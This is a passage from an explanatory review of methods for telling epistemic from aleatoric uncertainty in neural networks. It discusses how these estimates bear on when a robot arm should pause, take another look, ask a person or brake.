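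Other results support this, including the strong correlations mentioned at the start, from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best, but that aleatoric estimates were unreliable on unfamiliar data. The size of VLAs may add to the problem, since *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that epistemic estimates can vanish as networks grow.

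However, the two estimates can be correlated even when both are correct. A blurred photograph of a rare animal is both ambiguous and unfamiliar, so both estimates should be high. De Jong and colleagues make this argument and show that an ensemble trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, isolated epistemic uncertainty, although its aleatoric estimate still mixed the two kinds of uncertainty.

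Some newer methods separate the estimates during training. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives each estimate its own part of the network, with one part trained on prediction errors and the other on disagreement between human labellers. This substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the parts of a prediction chosen for correction depended on which estimate was used, which suggests that the two can support different responses. *HybridFlow* (2025) also reports low correlations on three regression datasets. To use the first approach, a robot would need training labels that show where people disagree, but standard demonstrations contain only one action per moment.

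Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, generate data for which they can calculate the true uncertainty, so they don't have to rely on correlations. Of the 17 methods, two that use Gaussian processes came closest to the true uncertainty. Most of the others missed systematic errors in the model's own predictions. For example, if a policy always reaches 3 cm too far to the left, their uncertainty estimates can stay low. The tests used tables of numbers, which are much simpler than robot images.

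Even perfectly separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty would not always identify the right response. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much of the usual data the model receives. Suppose a robot has handled only metal cups and now must lift a paper one. Another thousand runs with metal cups may never reveal whether its usual grip will crush the paper cup, but one careful squeeze would. An engineer who responded to the high epistemic score by collecting more metal-cup data would waste the effort.

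If the robot can wait safely, it can often try the simplest response first and check whether the score falls. After an alarm, an arm might pause, move its camera slightly and take another picture. If the score returns to normal, the first view was probably the problem and the arm can continue slowly. If the score stays high, the robot can ask a person, who may recognise the object or know that the grip is wrong. This process takes at least half a second, plus any wait for a person to answer, so it suits cases like an unfamiliar cup on a table. If a hand may be in the way, the arm should brake immediately, whichever kind of uncertainty raised the score.
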